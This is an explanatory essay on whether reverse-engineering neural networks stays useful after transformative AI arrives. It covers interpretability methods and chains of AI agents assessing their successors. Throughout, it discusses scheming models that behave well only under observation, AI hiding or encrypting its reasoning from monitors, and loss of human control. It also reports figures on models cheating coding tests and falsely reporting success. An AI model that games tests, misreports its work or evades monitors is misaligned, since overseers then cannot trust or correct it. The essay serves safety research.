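# The value of reverse-engineering AI systems after transformative AI arrives

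## What reverse-engineering a neural network means, and what "after arrival" means

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Practitioners also call it reverse-engineering, because they start from a finished system and work back to how it functions. This work is needed because developers design the training process but do not specify the capabilities it produces. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Fully explaining even one large model may take decades, and AI systems powerful enough to transform society may come much sooner. In that case, the field's main results would arrive after the event many of its researchers hoped to prepare for.

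### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a long calculation. A language model receives text as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the simplest kind of layer, which multiplies the incoming list x by a table of numbers W, adds a second list b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, giving σ(Wx + b). The numbers in W and b are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The intermediate lists are the activations, which change with the input, and a neuron is one position in such a list. Most language models are transformers, which alternate these layers with attention layers. An attention layer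 contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's.

Anyone who holds a network's weights has, in principle, all the information about its calculation, but not a description that a person can use. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, and researchers recognised this only afterwards.

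Some neurons stand for one thing, but many respond to a jumble of unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a direction in the activations that stands for something, so a particular pattern across many neurons might mean "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored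 all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

This packing causes interference. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so if two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, the first reads as 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. The error does little harm as long as few features are active together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could hold millions of features. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also cites findings that some meaningful features have a more intricate geometry than a single direction.

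The usual tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts an activation list h into a list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original as b + Dz, where each column of the table D is a candidate feature direction. Training penalises the rebuilding error and the use of many coefficients at once. Researchers then label each coefficient according to the texts that switch it on. The procedure doesn't reward finding the directions that the network itself uses, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives reasons for caution. A concept can split across several coefficients. In one experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, a common design recovered 98.4 percent of the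 features when it could use 20 coefficients per input, but 23.4 percent when it could use 50. In several settings, autoencoders also earned similar average interpretability scores whether the underlying network had trained or random weights, so a good score alone is weak evidence of a learned computation.

### A small circuit, and how researchers test it

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one computation. The standard small example in language models is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied at Anthropic, an AI company. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit makes "sat" a likelier next word. It needs two attention heads in different layers:

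1. The earlier head copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries a mark that amounts to "came after *cat*".
2. At the second "cat", the later head searches for positions with that mark, finds "sat", and raises its probability.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the network is not looking up a stored phrase. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit takes two layers because "sat" and the second "cat" start with no information in common, so the first layer has to supply the shared information. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never develop the circuit. When they changed the design so that a single head could match on the preceding token directly, one-layer models also gained the ability to learn from earlier text.

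An account like this is a hypothesis, and reading the activations cannot confirm it. A direction may predict whether the subject of a sentence is plural even though the network doesn't use that direction. To show that the network uses it, a researcher has to intervene in the computation. In ablation, the researcher removes a part, often by replacing its output with its average output over many texts. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies a part's activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network actually computes, as judged by such tests.

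How much induction heads contribute to in-context learning depends on how it is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured it as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When they removed induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all of this gain disappeared. For large models they had only correlations, as they acknowledged, and they hypothesized that induction heads explain most in-context learning there too. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this hypothesis on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They used a measure closer to what users care about, accuracy on a task that the prompt explains through ten worked examples. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy, but some of those heads also acted as function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples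 illustrate. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion weights reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. On the older measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads. These results don't undermine the original circuit, but the broad claim about few-shot learning in large models looks wrong.

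A removal test can also miss a mechanism that the network does use. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) took several models and removed the heads that copy text token by token. The models then failed to copy nonsense strings but copied English words as well as before, because other heads carry the meaning of whole words and could copy them instead. Someone who had tested only English word lists would have concluded that the removed heads did nothing. But when 32 of the token-copying heads were removed from Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, it paraphrased a sentence that it had previously copied word for word.

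Swapping can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a false explanation look correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a result from Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed a model's answer by sending a signal through a pathway that is normally dormant. Good practice therefore includes testing alternative pathways, and a circuit claim holds only for the behaviours and inputs on which researchers have tested it.

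### Full understanding, partial understanding, and the evidence for each

Ambitious interpretability aims at a near-complete, rigorously tested account of how a network works. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that a researcher at OpenAI wrote in a personal capacity, compares such an account to a debugger. Without one, programmers add print statements throughout their code and guess from the partial output what is happening. According to the essay, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that its author can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them as they go. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour. They have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The newer results come from models trained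 from scratch to be readable, so the comparison somewhat overstates the progress.

Pragmatic interpretability uses partial knowledge of a network's internals on concrete safety tasks, and its practitioners judge it by measured results. A benchmark in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrates this approach, though its task is unrelated to safety. It tested methods for making a model answer in a chosen language by adding a direction to its activations. A direction computed by subtracting average activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to sparse-autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two tests used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. A pragmatist would still choose the simpler direction for this task, although the comparison does little to explain how the model represents language.

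Both programmes supply white-box evidence, which comes from a model's weights and activations. Black-box evidence comes only from inputs and outputs. Evaluators question a model or place it in staged situations, then record what it does. The written reasoning that many models produce before answering is also output, so it is black-box evidence. Levine notes that current safety practice relies on this reasoning. Researchers investigating the July 2026 attack by hundreds of AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, worked from the agents' readable reasoning. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. White-box evidence would matter most where two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that shares its developers' aims and one that behaves well only while people are watching will pass the same tests.

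### Arrival, and the chain of successors

*Transparency and AGI safety*, an older essay on the uses of interpretability, defines transformative AI by its effect on society, whatever the system's design, as AI that brings about a social transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The essay separately defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at producing new insights in technical safety research. A laboratory could have such an AI for some time before much changed outside the laboratory.

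Arrival is therefore a period rather than a single date. The Industrial Revolution took generations, and although AI may move much faster, its capabilities come unevenly, and firms, courts and armies take time to reorganise around them. "Arrival" covers the time these changes take. Stronger systems keep appearing during and after it, and somebody has to decide whether to trust each one.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a simple model of how those decisions might go. It treats AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1, which means making it pursue the aims that people intend. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which is a calibrated estimate, from all the evidence, of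 the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Calibrated means that about nine in ten of the systems given a 90 percent probability are in fact not scheming. A scheming agent covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, so merely cheating on the odd test does not count. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. The assessment of Agent N+1 must therefore also cover whether people will be able to judge its research.

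The whole plan depends on its assumption that Agent 0 is not scheming. Its proponents hope that each step in capability will be small enough for Agent N to handle the research that Agent N+1 requires. But small doubts about each agent add up. If ten successive agents were each judged 98 percent likely to be sound, given that every earlier agent was sound, the chance that all ten were sound would be 0.98^10, or about 82 percent.

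In the early stage, people set the targets and put the assessment together, mostly from behavioural experiments with some white-box evidence. Later, the agents propose the research directions and increasingly write the assessments, while people review the results much as a funding body reviews the results of its grants. Bowkis and colleagues focus on assessments that contain errors nobody notices. They set aside sabotage by a scheming agent and the case in which nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it.

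### Three meanings of verification

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "verify". To verify a system is to establish that it has some property on every input it could receive, for example that it will never reveal a certain secret. *Transparency and AGI safety* points out that the verifier must first characterise the space of possible inputs, which looks hard for systems that accept almost anything.

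Verifying a claim about a system is a narrower task. Someone claims that two particular attention heads perform copying, or that Agent N+1 has no mechanism for recognising when it is being tested, and others check the claim with interventions like those researchers tried on induction heads. Claims of absence are harder to verify because a checker has to rule out every place the mechanism might be. In the chain of agents, an AI system will often be making the claim.

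Verifying a state's compliance means finding out whether its government is keeping an agreement. Levine mentions a bill before the UK House of Commons to ban superintelligence, and the possibility that an international agreement might one day maintain such a ban. An inspector under that agreement would want to know whether anyone had trained a forbidden system. Fully understanding the network they were shown would not reveal a second network in another building, and they might confirm that a declared model matches its declaration without understanding how it works.

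### The question

If fully understanding a large network takes decades and transformative AI arrives first, the work would be wasted if the only decision that mattered were whether to build the first such system. But it may still be useful, because Agent N+1 will need an assessment whether or not society has already changed, and so will its successor. By then, however, Agent N may do interpretability research faster than any person, and a result that took human researchers ten years might take it an afternoon. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposed calling a research agenda promising if it could lead somewhere "given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour". Whether that standard is sensible depends on the payoff window, the period in which a research result can still change a decision that matters, and on whether it closes when transformative AI arrives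 or stays open for the systems that follow.

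## The case that understanding keeps its value after arrival

The argument against slow research on the insides of AI systems is mostly about timing. If a full account will take decades and transformative AI is only years away, researchers would do more good on projects they can finish in time. One participant in *Broad Timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a general version of this case. The participant puts the chance that AI systems will fully automate AI research and development at perhaps 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. They argue that work aimed at these early dates has more leverage because few people are doing it, it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less, and the early scenarios are riskier.

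This is a good reason to put much of the field's effort into quick results, but late results would be worthless only if the payoff window also closed on arrival. Postponing all slow work has a downside too, since some strategies that pay off on long timelines lose value unless somebody starts on them now, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*.

The opposite conclusion, that understanding keeps its value after arrival, needs five premises:

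1. Decisions after arrival still depend on what AI systems are like inside.
2. People can still act on the answer.
3. Behaviour alone does not settle it.
4. Understanding gained earlier carries over to later systems, or speeds up later work on them.
5. People who did not do the research can trust its result.

No writer seems to defend all five, and the conclusion fails if any one of them does. For example, a perfect diagnosis of a system is useless to people who can no longer switch the system off, or to a government that distrusts the people who made the diagnosis.

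### What the premises rest on

The hardest decisions about which systems to trust probably come after arrival. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike says alignment is currently "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the model of successive agents with Bowkis and colleagues, similarly says in an interview summarised by Tom Reed that the companies' plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

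AI systems may do much of the judging themselves. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a future in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building aligned successors and also make the strategic decisions. For that to go well, the systems must be aligned and competent enough, and they must not be scheming, which is a matter of their internal workings.

An early form of this arrangement already exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, carried out the later training of an unfinished version of another, Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored close to the released version on alignment in Petri, a tool that audits models through their behaviour. A monitor that reviewed 1,601 of the automated researchers' runs flagged 39 for cheating, and none of the confirmed attempts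 became a reported method. The paper lists predicting the next generation's failures from what is known about this one as future work.

How long people can act on what they learn about AI systems depends on when they stop checking the systems' work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping automated alignment research safe or sound. Before that point, people could do little of the research themselves and still have real power over it, because they could step in when they found a problem. After hand-off, a discovery about a system's internals would change nothing unless the AI systems in charge used it. Redwood Research thinks it safest to defer to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than automating safety work requires. Under that plan, hand-off would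 come early, and human understanding would have to be useful before then, in a period that could be much shorter than the transition.

One argument for continuing to study models' internals is that a deceptive model can behave well in tests, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether it is aligned. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares questioning a model about its honesty to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may teach the questioner something, but nobody should rely on them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote out their reasoning, hid their aims badly and fell for staged scenarios. He expects more capable models to act better in tests, which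 they are already getting better at recognising. He sees no equally basic reason why monitoring a model's internal processing must get harder with scale, because it is not clear that a smarter model can behave better under test without thinking about the test.

This argument is that no obstacle is known, but others have proposed some. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* warns that, in the worst case, an AI system might encrypt its thoughts. Another expects that using interpretability as a training signal will teach models to hide what it detects.

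A second argument for the premise does not involve deception. A commenter on *Automation collapse*, an essay connected with the safety-cases team at the UK's AI Security Institute, draws out the general principle that testing alone can hardly bound what a system will do across an enormous range of inputs, so somebody must either design the behaviour or understand the mechanism that produces it.

The proposed uses of later understanding depend most on different premises. Auditing a successor system depends most on understanding carrying over, because auditors will have built their tools on earlier systems and the successor may work differently. Checking what one AI system claims about the insides of another depends most on the premise that behaviour is not enough, because the claim is itself behaviour and would need no check if people could accept it as it stood. Treaty verification depends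 most on trust, since the finding has to convince a government that did none of the research. The premise that decisions depend on internals is also weaker for treaties, because many violations would consist of training a forbidden system in secret.

### What Olah, Amodei and Gao each claim

Chris Olah ran an interpretability team at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. His early thinking on the subject is recorded mainly in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Hubinger published in 2019 after long exchanges with Olah. Hubinger warned readers that it was his own interpretation. Olah's leading hope was that interpretability would give developers a mulligan, golfers' slang for a free second try. Developers would examine a system before deploying it, and if it had learned a dangerous substitute for the goal they intended, they would throw it away and train another.

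Olah's team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example to classify pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A second researcher then had to work out the alteration by examining the network's internals, without seeing any of its mistakes.

Olah wanted auditing to continue as developers built more capable systems, so each successor could have its own second chance. But Hubinger's account includes two limits. First, the method helps only if the AI system is not actively trying to deceive the tools, and such deception is what worries people most about later systems. Second, Olah expected models to become easier to understand only up to a point. He had noticed that InceptionV1, a stronger image classifier than the older AlexNet, had crisper concepts, and he guessed that the trend would continue until roughly human-level performance. Beyond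 that, he thought, concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people. Hubinger inferred that interpretability should remain useful up to artificial general intelligence, but perhaps not far past it. He added that this would still be quite valuable if progress was continuous, and that an overseer with AI assistance might avoid the decline altogether.

Evidence from language models counts against the first half of that guess. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic turned from image models to language, a few neurons were readable and the vast majority were an incoherent mixture. Superposition was much worse in language models than in vision models. Olah had imagined that with enough patience, even if it meant inspecting every neuron, researchers would be able to translate a model faithfully into readable code. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million readable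 concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the concepts found would be about 3 percent of the total at best.

Amodei's own claim is about what must happen before arrival. He describes a race between interpretability and the power of the models, and he wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would very probably catch tendencies to deceive or to seek power. He bet strongly that the field would get there in five to ten years, or roughly 2030 to 2035, but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could come as soon as 2026 or 2027. He proposed two ways to close this gap. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and export controls on chips might give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, part of which they could use for interpretability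 work. By his own figures, the second measure would not be enough alone, because a two-year delay from 2027 reaches only 2029.

Amodei does say that every advance helps, so an unfinished scanner is better than none. But in his essay, the difference that matters is whether the problem is solved before or after powerful AI arrives. Anyone who cites him for the value of late understanding is using his reasons for distrusting AI behaviour but not his conclusion.

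Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, comes closer to the after-arrival argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He thinks artificial general intelligence will probably look very different from current models, so he prefers knowledge that applies beyond them. He compares an alignment method that works for unknown reasons to software that somebody repaired by changing vaguely relevant settings until the fault went away. Nobody can tell when such a repair will stop working. A method is more likely to survive a change of system if developers understand why it works, and if it doesn't survive, they may at least see the failure coming.

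Gao also expects understanding to build on itself. He thinks a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He sees this as a way to work up to the largest models, which his team's current technique cannot reach directly. This suggests that understanding smaller models would still be useful after transformative AI arrives, though Gao does not draw that conclusion himself. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes the related suggestion that unfinished human research could direct the AI systems that take over the research.

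A commenter on Gao's essay replies that full understanding is unattainable if it means that some person can answer any question about the system, because no person can hold that much detail. Unlimited time for one question does not help much, because to be certain of the answer, the person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. A looser standard that accepts good approximate arguments instead of proof is hard to meet in practice, because networks compensate when researchers remove a part, and some attention heads work against the answer that other heads promote. The commenter adds that someone who settles for the looser standard might as well call the work pragmatic.

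That objection is serious, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has a programme that tries to avoid part of it by having machines find the explanations. But the same commenter also judged many of the ambitious projects more likely than others to generalise to very different future systems. Gao and his critic largely agree about whether understanding would carry over, but disagree about how much understanding anyone can get.

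### Why the chain needs evidence from outside it

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of how the assessments in their chain of agents could mislead. Agent N has written ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but it may be much higher if they all rest on the same mistaken picture of how AI agents work.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people start out thinking it as likely as not that Agent N+1 is scheming, and each favourable paper is twice as likely to appear if it is not. Ten independent papers multiply the odds of soundness by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and leave about a 0.1 percent chance of scheming. Now suppose all ten share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false a schemer would produce favourable results as often as a sound system. The ten papers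 then multiply the odds by only

1 / (0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 9.9,

which leaves about a 9 percent chance of scheming. Further papers of the same kind hardly help, because the multiplier can never exceed 10. A single new result of the same strength that does not depend on the shared assumption would cut the chance to about 5 percent. One study from outside the chain would do more than a thousand from inside it.

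Agents from the same developer will tend to share such assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues list common weights, training data and reward signals as sources of correlated error, along with biases that human reviewers share. Using models from rival companies may help less than hoped. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance, and found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. The overlap would therefore grow along the chain as people come to depend on the chain more.

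Interpretability might supply the outside evidence because it examines the weights and does not depend on what any agent reports. Amodei compares the methods that shape a model's conduct to training data in ordinary machine learning, and says interpretability should serve as the hidden test set, which engineers keep separate to check the results of training. He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on interpretability signals, because doing so destroys the signals' independence. Even consulting them too often during one training run, and adjusting the training each time, gradually reduces that independence.

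However, white-box evidence isn't automatically independent. Bowkis and colleagues class signals from a model's internals as indirect measures that people must interpret, and they point out that two papers using the same interpretability technique are correlated. If Agent N chooses the technique, runs it and writes up the result, any blind spot it has will affect the assessment again. The behavior of current models is a reason to be careful with such write-ups. According to developers' figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

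One partial remedy, suggested by a participant in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, is a varied population of AI researchers that fail in slightly different ways and catch one another's failures, partly by reading one another's internals. Human understanding is a stronger remedy where people have it, and *Automation collapse* explains why no amount of automated testing makes it unnecessary. If an AI system invents a training method and people check only the results of experiments on the trained models, they still need an argument for why those results imply safety. That argument deserves the same scrutiny as one for a method that people invented. If they instead accept the AI system's own argument, they have to be able to follow it.

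An interpretability result is useful here because others can repeat it. If Agent N reports that a certain mechanism drives a behaviour, a sceptic with access to the weights can test the report by ablating that mechanism. The sceptic need not trust Agent N, but must know enough about networks to judge whether the test fits the claim, and that knowledge has to come from outside the chain of agents.

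### Four futures

How much this understanding is worth depends on what happens after transformative AI arrives. The table lists four possibilities, and a real future could pass through several of them.

| Future | What people can still decide | Value of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Slow transition: capability rises in small steps over years or decades | Whether to deploy, retrain or withdraw each new system | High. Even a late tool can inform the assessments that remain |
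| Rapid takeoff: AI systems speed up AI research and capability leaps within months | A few large choices, above all when to hand over to AI systems | Uncertain. It rests on what people understand at the start and on how much new work they can check |
| Negotiated pause: states or companies agree to hold capability down | When to resume, and on what evidence | Very high, if rivals trust the findings |
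| Loss of control: AI systems act against human decisions and people cannot stop them | Nothing that matters | Near zero |

The argument that understanding keeps its value is easiest to make for a slow transition, the scenario in which Hubinger thought Olah's approach would still be useful. If a reliable technique arrives ten years late but developers are still releasing systems that they can withdraw, it is too late for some decisions but can inform the rest. Its value would fall once people handed over responsibility or, if Olah's guess is right, once systems outgrew human concepts.

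Carlsmith fears that in a rapid takeoff, abundant AI labour will accelerate capabilities while safety work still depends on scarce, slow humans, who run out of time. Understanding then helps only if AI systems accelerate it too and people can still follow what the systems find. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger supports using automated researchers but does not want people to leave the hard problems to them. He argues that researchers who have never worked on a problem do not know what to ask of an automated researcher and cannot tell how well it is doing. He also doubts that there will be time to do everything at the end.

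A pause would ease time pressure, and it would also require a decision about whether it is safe to continue, which depends on evidence about models' internals. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan in which a developer with a lead over its rivals uses most of that lead for a safety pause, then hands over to AI systems, keeping some of the lead so that they too can proceed carefully. According to Reed's summary, Irving wants to slow development now and use the time to pursue a much wider range of alignment research. In 2025, Amodei doubted that even companies within democratic countries would slow down without truly compelling evidence of danger. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence, so it might help bring about the pause in which it would be most useful.

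Once people have lost control to AI systems, they can't act on an accurate account of those systems. The account might even help the systems, since Carlsmith expects that AI systems that escaped human control would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for their own successors.

Anyone who thinks the last future will quickly follow arrival should value late understanding almost as little as the deadline argument implies. The participant in *Broad Timelines* thinks early arrival is riskier. If that is right, an early date reduces the value of late research by making the worst future more likely. But if people remained in charge after an early arrival, they would still have a long series of new systems to judge.

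## The case that full understanding is unlikely or comes too late

All five premises assume that research on networks will eventually produce useful understanding. Several people who know the field well doubt this, for four separate reasons. A full account of a large network may be out of reach. Partial tools may be enough without one. Evidence from inside a model may be no more reliable than evidence from its behaviour. Simpler methods may do each of the proposed jobs better. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest, and they have different consequences for research that pays off late.

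### Is a full account possible?

Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind, and his podcast interviewer Rob Wiblin calls him one of the founding figures of mechanistic interpretability. Nanda used to think that interpretability was the only realistic way to make the safeguards on powerful AI highly reliable, but he gave up that view in a personal essay in May 2025, prompted by Amodei's. He no longer expects current research on models' internals or behaviour to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring a superintelligent system, though he is not very confident in this forecast. By "highly reliable" he means roughly a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

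Part of his case is that nobody knows what a large network is computing, so researchers have to judge their explanations by indirect measures of varying quality. Their tools also miss things. Networks seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns, and the tail is much harder to explain. Nobody can say how much of a network researchers would have to understand, 90 percent or 99.99 percent, to rule out a mechanism for deception.

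This last difficulty matters a great deal for safety assessments. Suppose one system in ten is scheming, and a tool raises an alarm on 30 percent of schemers and 1 percent of other systems. An alarm would raise the probability that a system is scheming from 10 percent to about 77 percent, but the absence of an alarm would lower it only to about 7 percent. Such a tool could provide strong evidence that a successor is scheming but only weak evidence that it isn't.

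Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that Nanda's team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering over the preceding year because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. One obstacle was approximation error. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations imperfectly, and whatever it fails to rebuild stays unexplained. The team sees no sign of this error going away. The error also doesn't seem to be just interference between overlapping features, because larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left out.

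Another obstacle is self-repair, in which a researcher disables one part of a network and other parts make up for it, much as the whole-word heads did in Feucht and colleagues' copying experiment.

Full understanding is harder to reach when an AI acts as an agent over many steps. Circuit studies have typically explained why a model prefers one next token to another, but an agent produces a long series of tokens, each partly by chance, and it calls outside tools and reacts to the results. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, which summarises a talk at MIT, argues that advanced systems will do much of their thinking outside the network, in their surroundings. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), gives the example of a system that looks up a recipe book and follows it. An auditor could read the book too, but a full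 account of the network would then be only part of the explanation.

Better methods might overcome some of these obstacles, and Google DeepMind's team says it cannot rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment. But no improvement in tools would answer the objection that models contain too much detail for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind. An explanation of about a kilobyte would be roughly a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short explanation were possible, they argue, the model could probably have been much smaller. They quote the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contained a pedestrian,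 the problem would have been solved ages ago. A short explanation therefore has to leave out edge cases, which are often where the danger is. The commenter who told Gao that no person could hold all of a model's detail made much the same objection.

This is a strong argument against summarising a whole model, but an assessor rarely needs a summary. Nobody can condense an encyclopedia into a paragraph, but anyone can look up whether it has an article on Peru. Checking whether any page contains a false statement about Peru, however, requires searching the whole work. Similarly, an assessor may be able to find a mechanism for recognising tests if the model has one where researchers expect it. Showing that the model has no such mechanism anywhere requires something much closer to the full account that the objection rules out.

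Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists are not discouraged by their harder task. He is right that researchers have far better access to a network than biologists have to a cell. But biologists have done useful work without fully understanding any organism, which is an argument for aiming for less than full understanding of AI systems.

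### Are partial tools enough?

Google DeepMind's team now measures its progress with proxy tasks. It first picks a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence) going well, then looks for a task on today's models that gives measurable feedback on progress towards it. For example, if the goal is to identify hidden aims in future systems, the task can be to find a hidden aim in a current model, as in the auditing game Olah's team played.

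One project the team supervised shows how much a partial explanation can achieve. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over an earlier step. The base model was decent at backtracking when made to continue from "Wait", so they guessed that it could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Their explanation gave a prediction they could test without a circuit diagram.

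Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team warns that a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It also has doubts about a well-known version of the hidden-aim game, in which the searchers received training data that included the suspicious documents. Some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a real system.

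The team wants its research to pay off within about ten years, mainly because it values tight feedback loops. It would want these even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and that researchers who can check each step get further with the same effort. It also puts enough probability on AGI within two to five years to particularly value work that pays off by then.

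If reverse-engineering AI systems can still be useful after transformative AI arrives, there is less reason to hurry. But the extra time would not help researchers who lack the feedback to tell whether they are making progress.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao responds that ambitious work does have good feedback. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can replace the feature's real activations with those the explanation predicts and measure how much the model's performance drops. To test a circuit, they can disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method fails the strictest versions of such tests, so there is plenty of room to improve.

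Google DeepMind's team has reason to be wary of the field's own measures. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately. But six months after the first prominent results, it did not feel it had learned much about whether the method could make any activation readable. It learned more by testing practical predictions. For example, it had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team therefore wants ambitious research to be judged partly by how useful it is on tasks.

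The two sides are closer here than they first appear, because both test predictions. The team accepts any falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task, provided the result is meaningful outside interpretability's own vocabulary. In its example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. Gao's circuit tests also involve predicting what happens after an intervention, but so far there is no evidence that success on small models built to be readable helps with large ones.

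*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging all research by tasks favours whatever beats the benchmark, whether or not it produces understanding, because work on internals is expensive and has to compete with black-box methods that avoid the expense. A reader of the Google DeepMind essay objects that almost nobody can foresee the uses of the most important breakthroughs, and asks what Newton or Darwin would have done if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. These examples are a biased sample, because people tend to forget the curiosity-driven programmes that went nowhere. The DeepMind team concedes that the objection might be right, and its members disagree about how much weight to give it. They agree that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but think that an additional researcher would usually do more good on a grounded problem.

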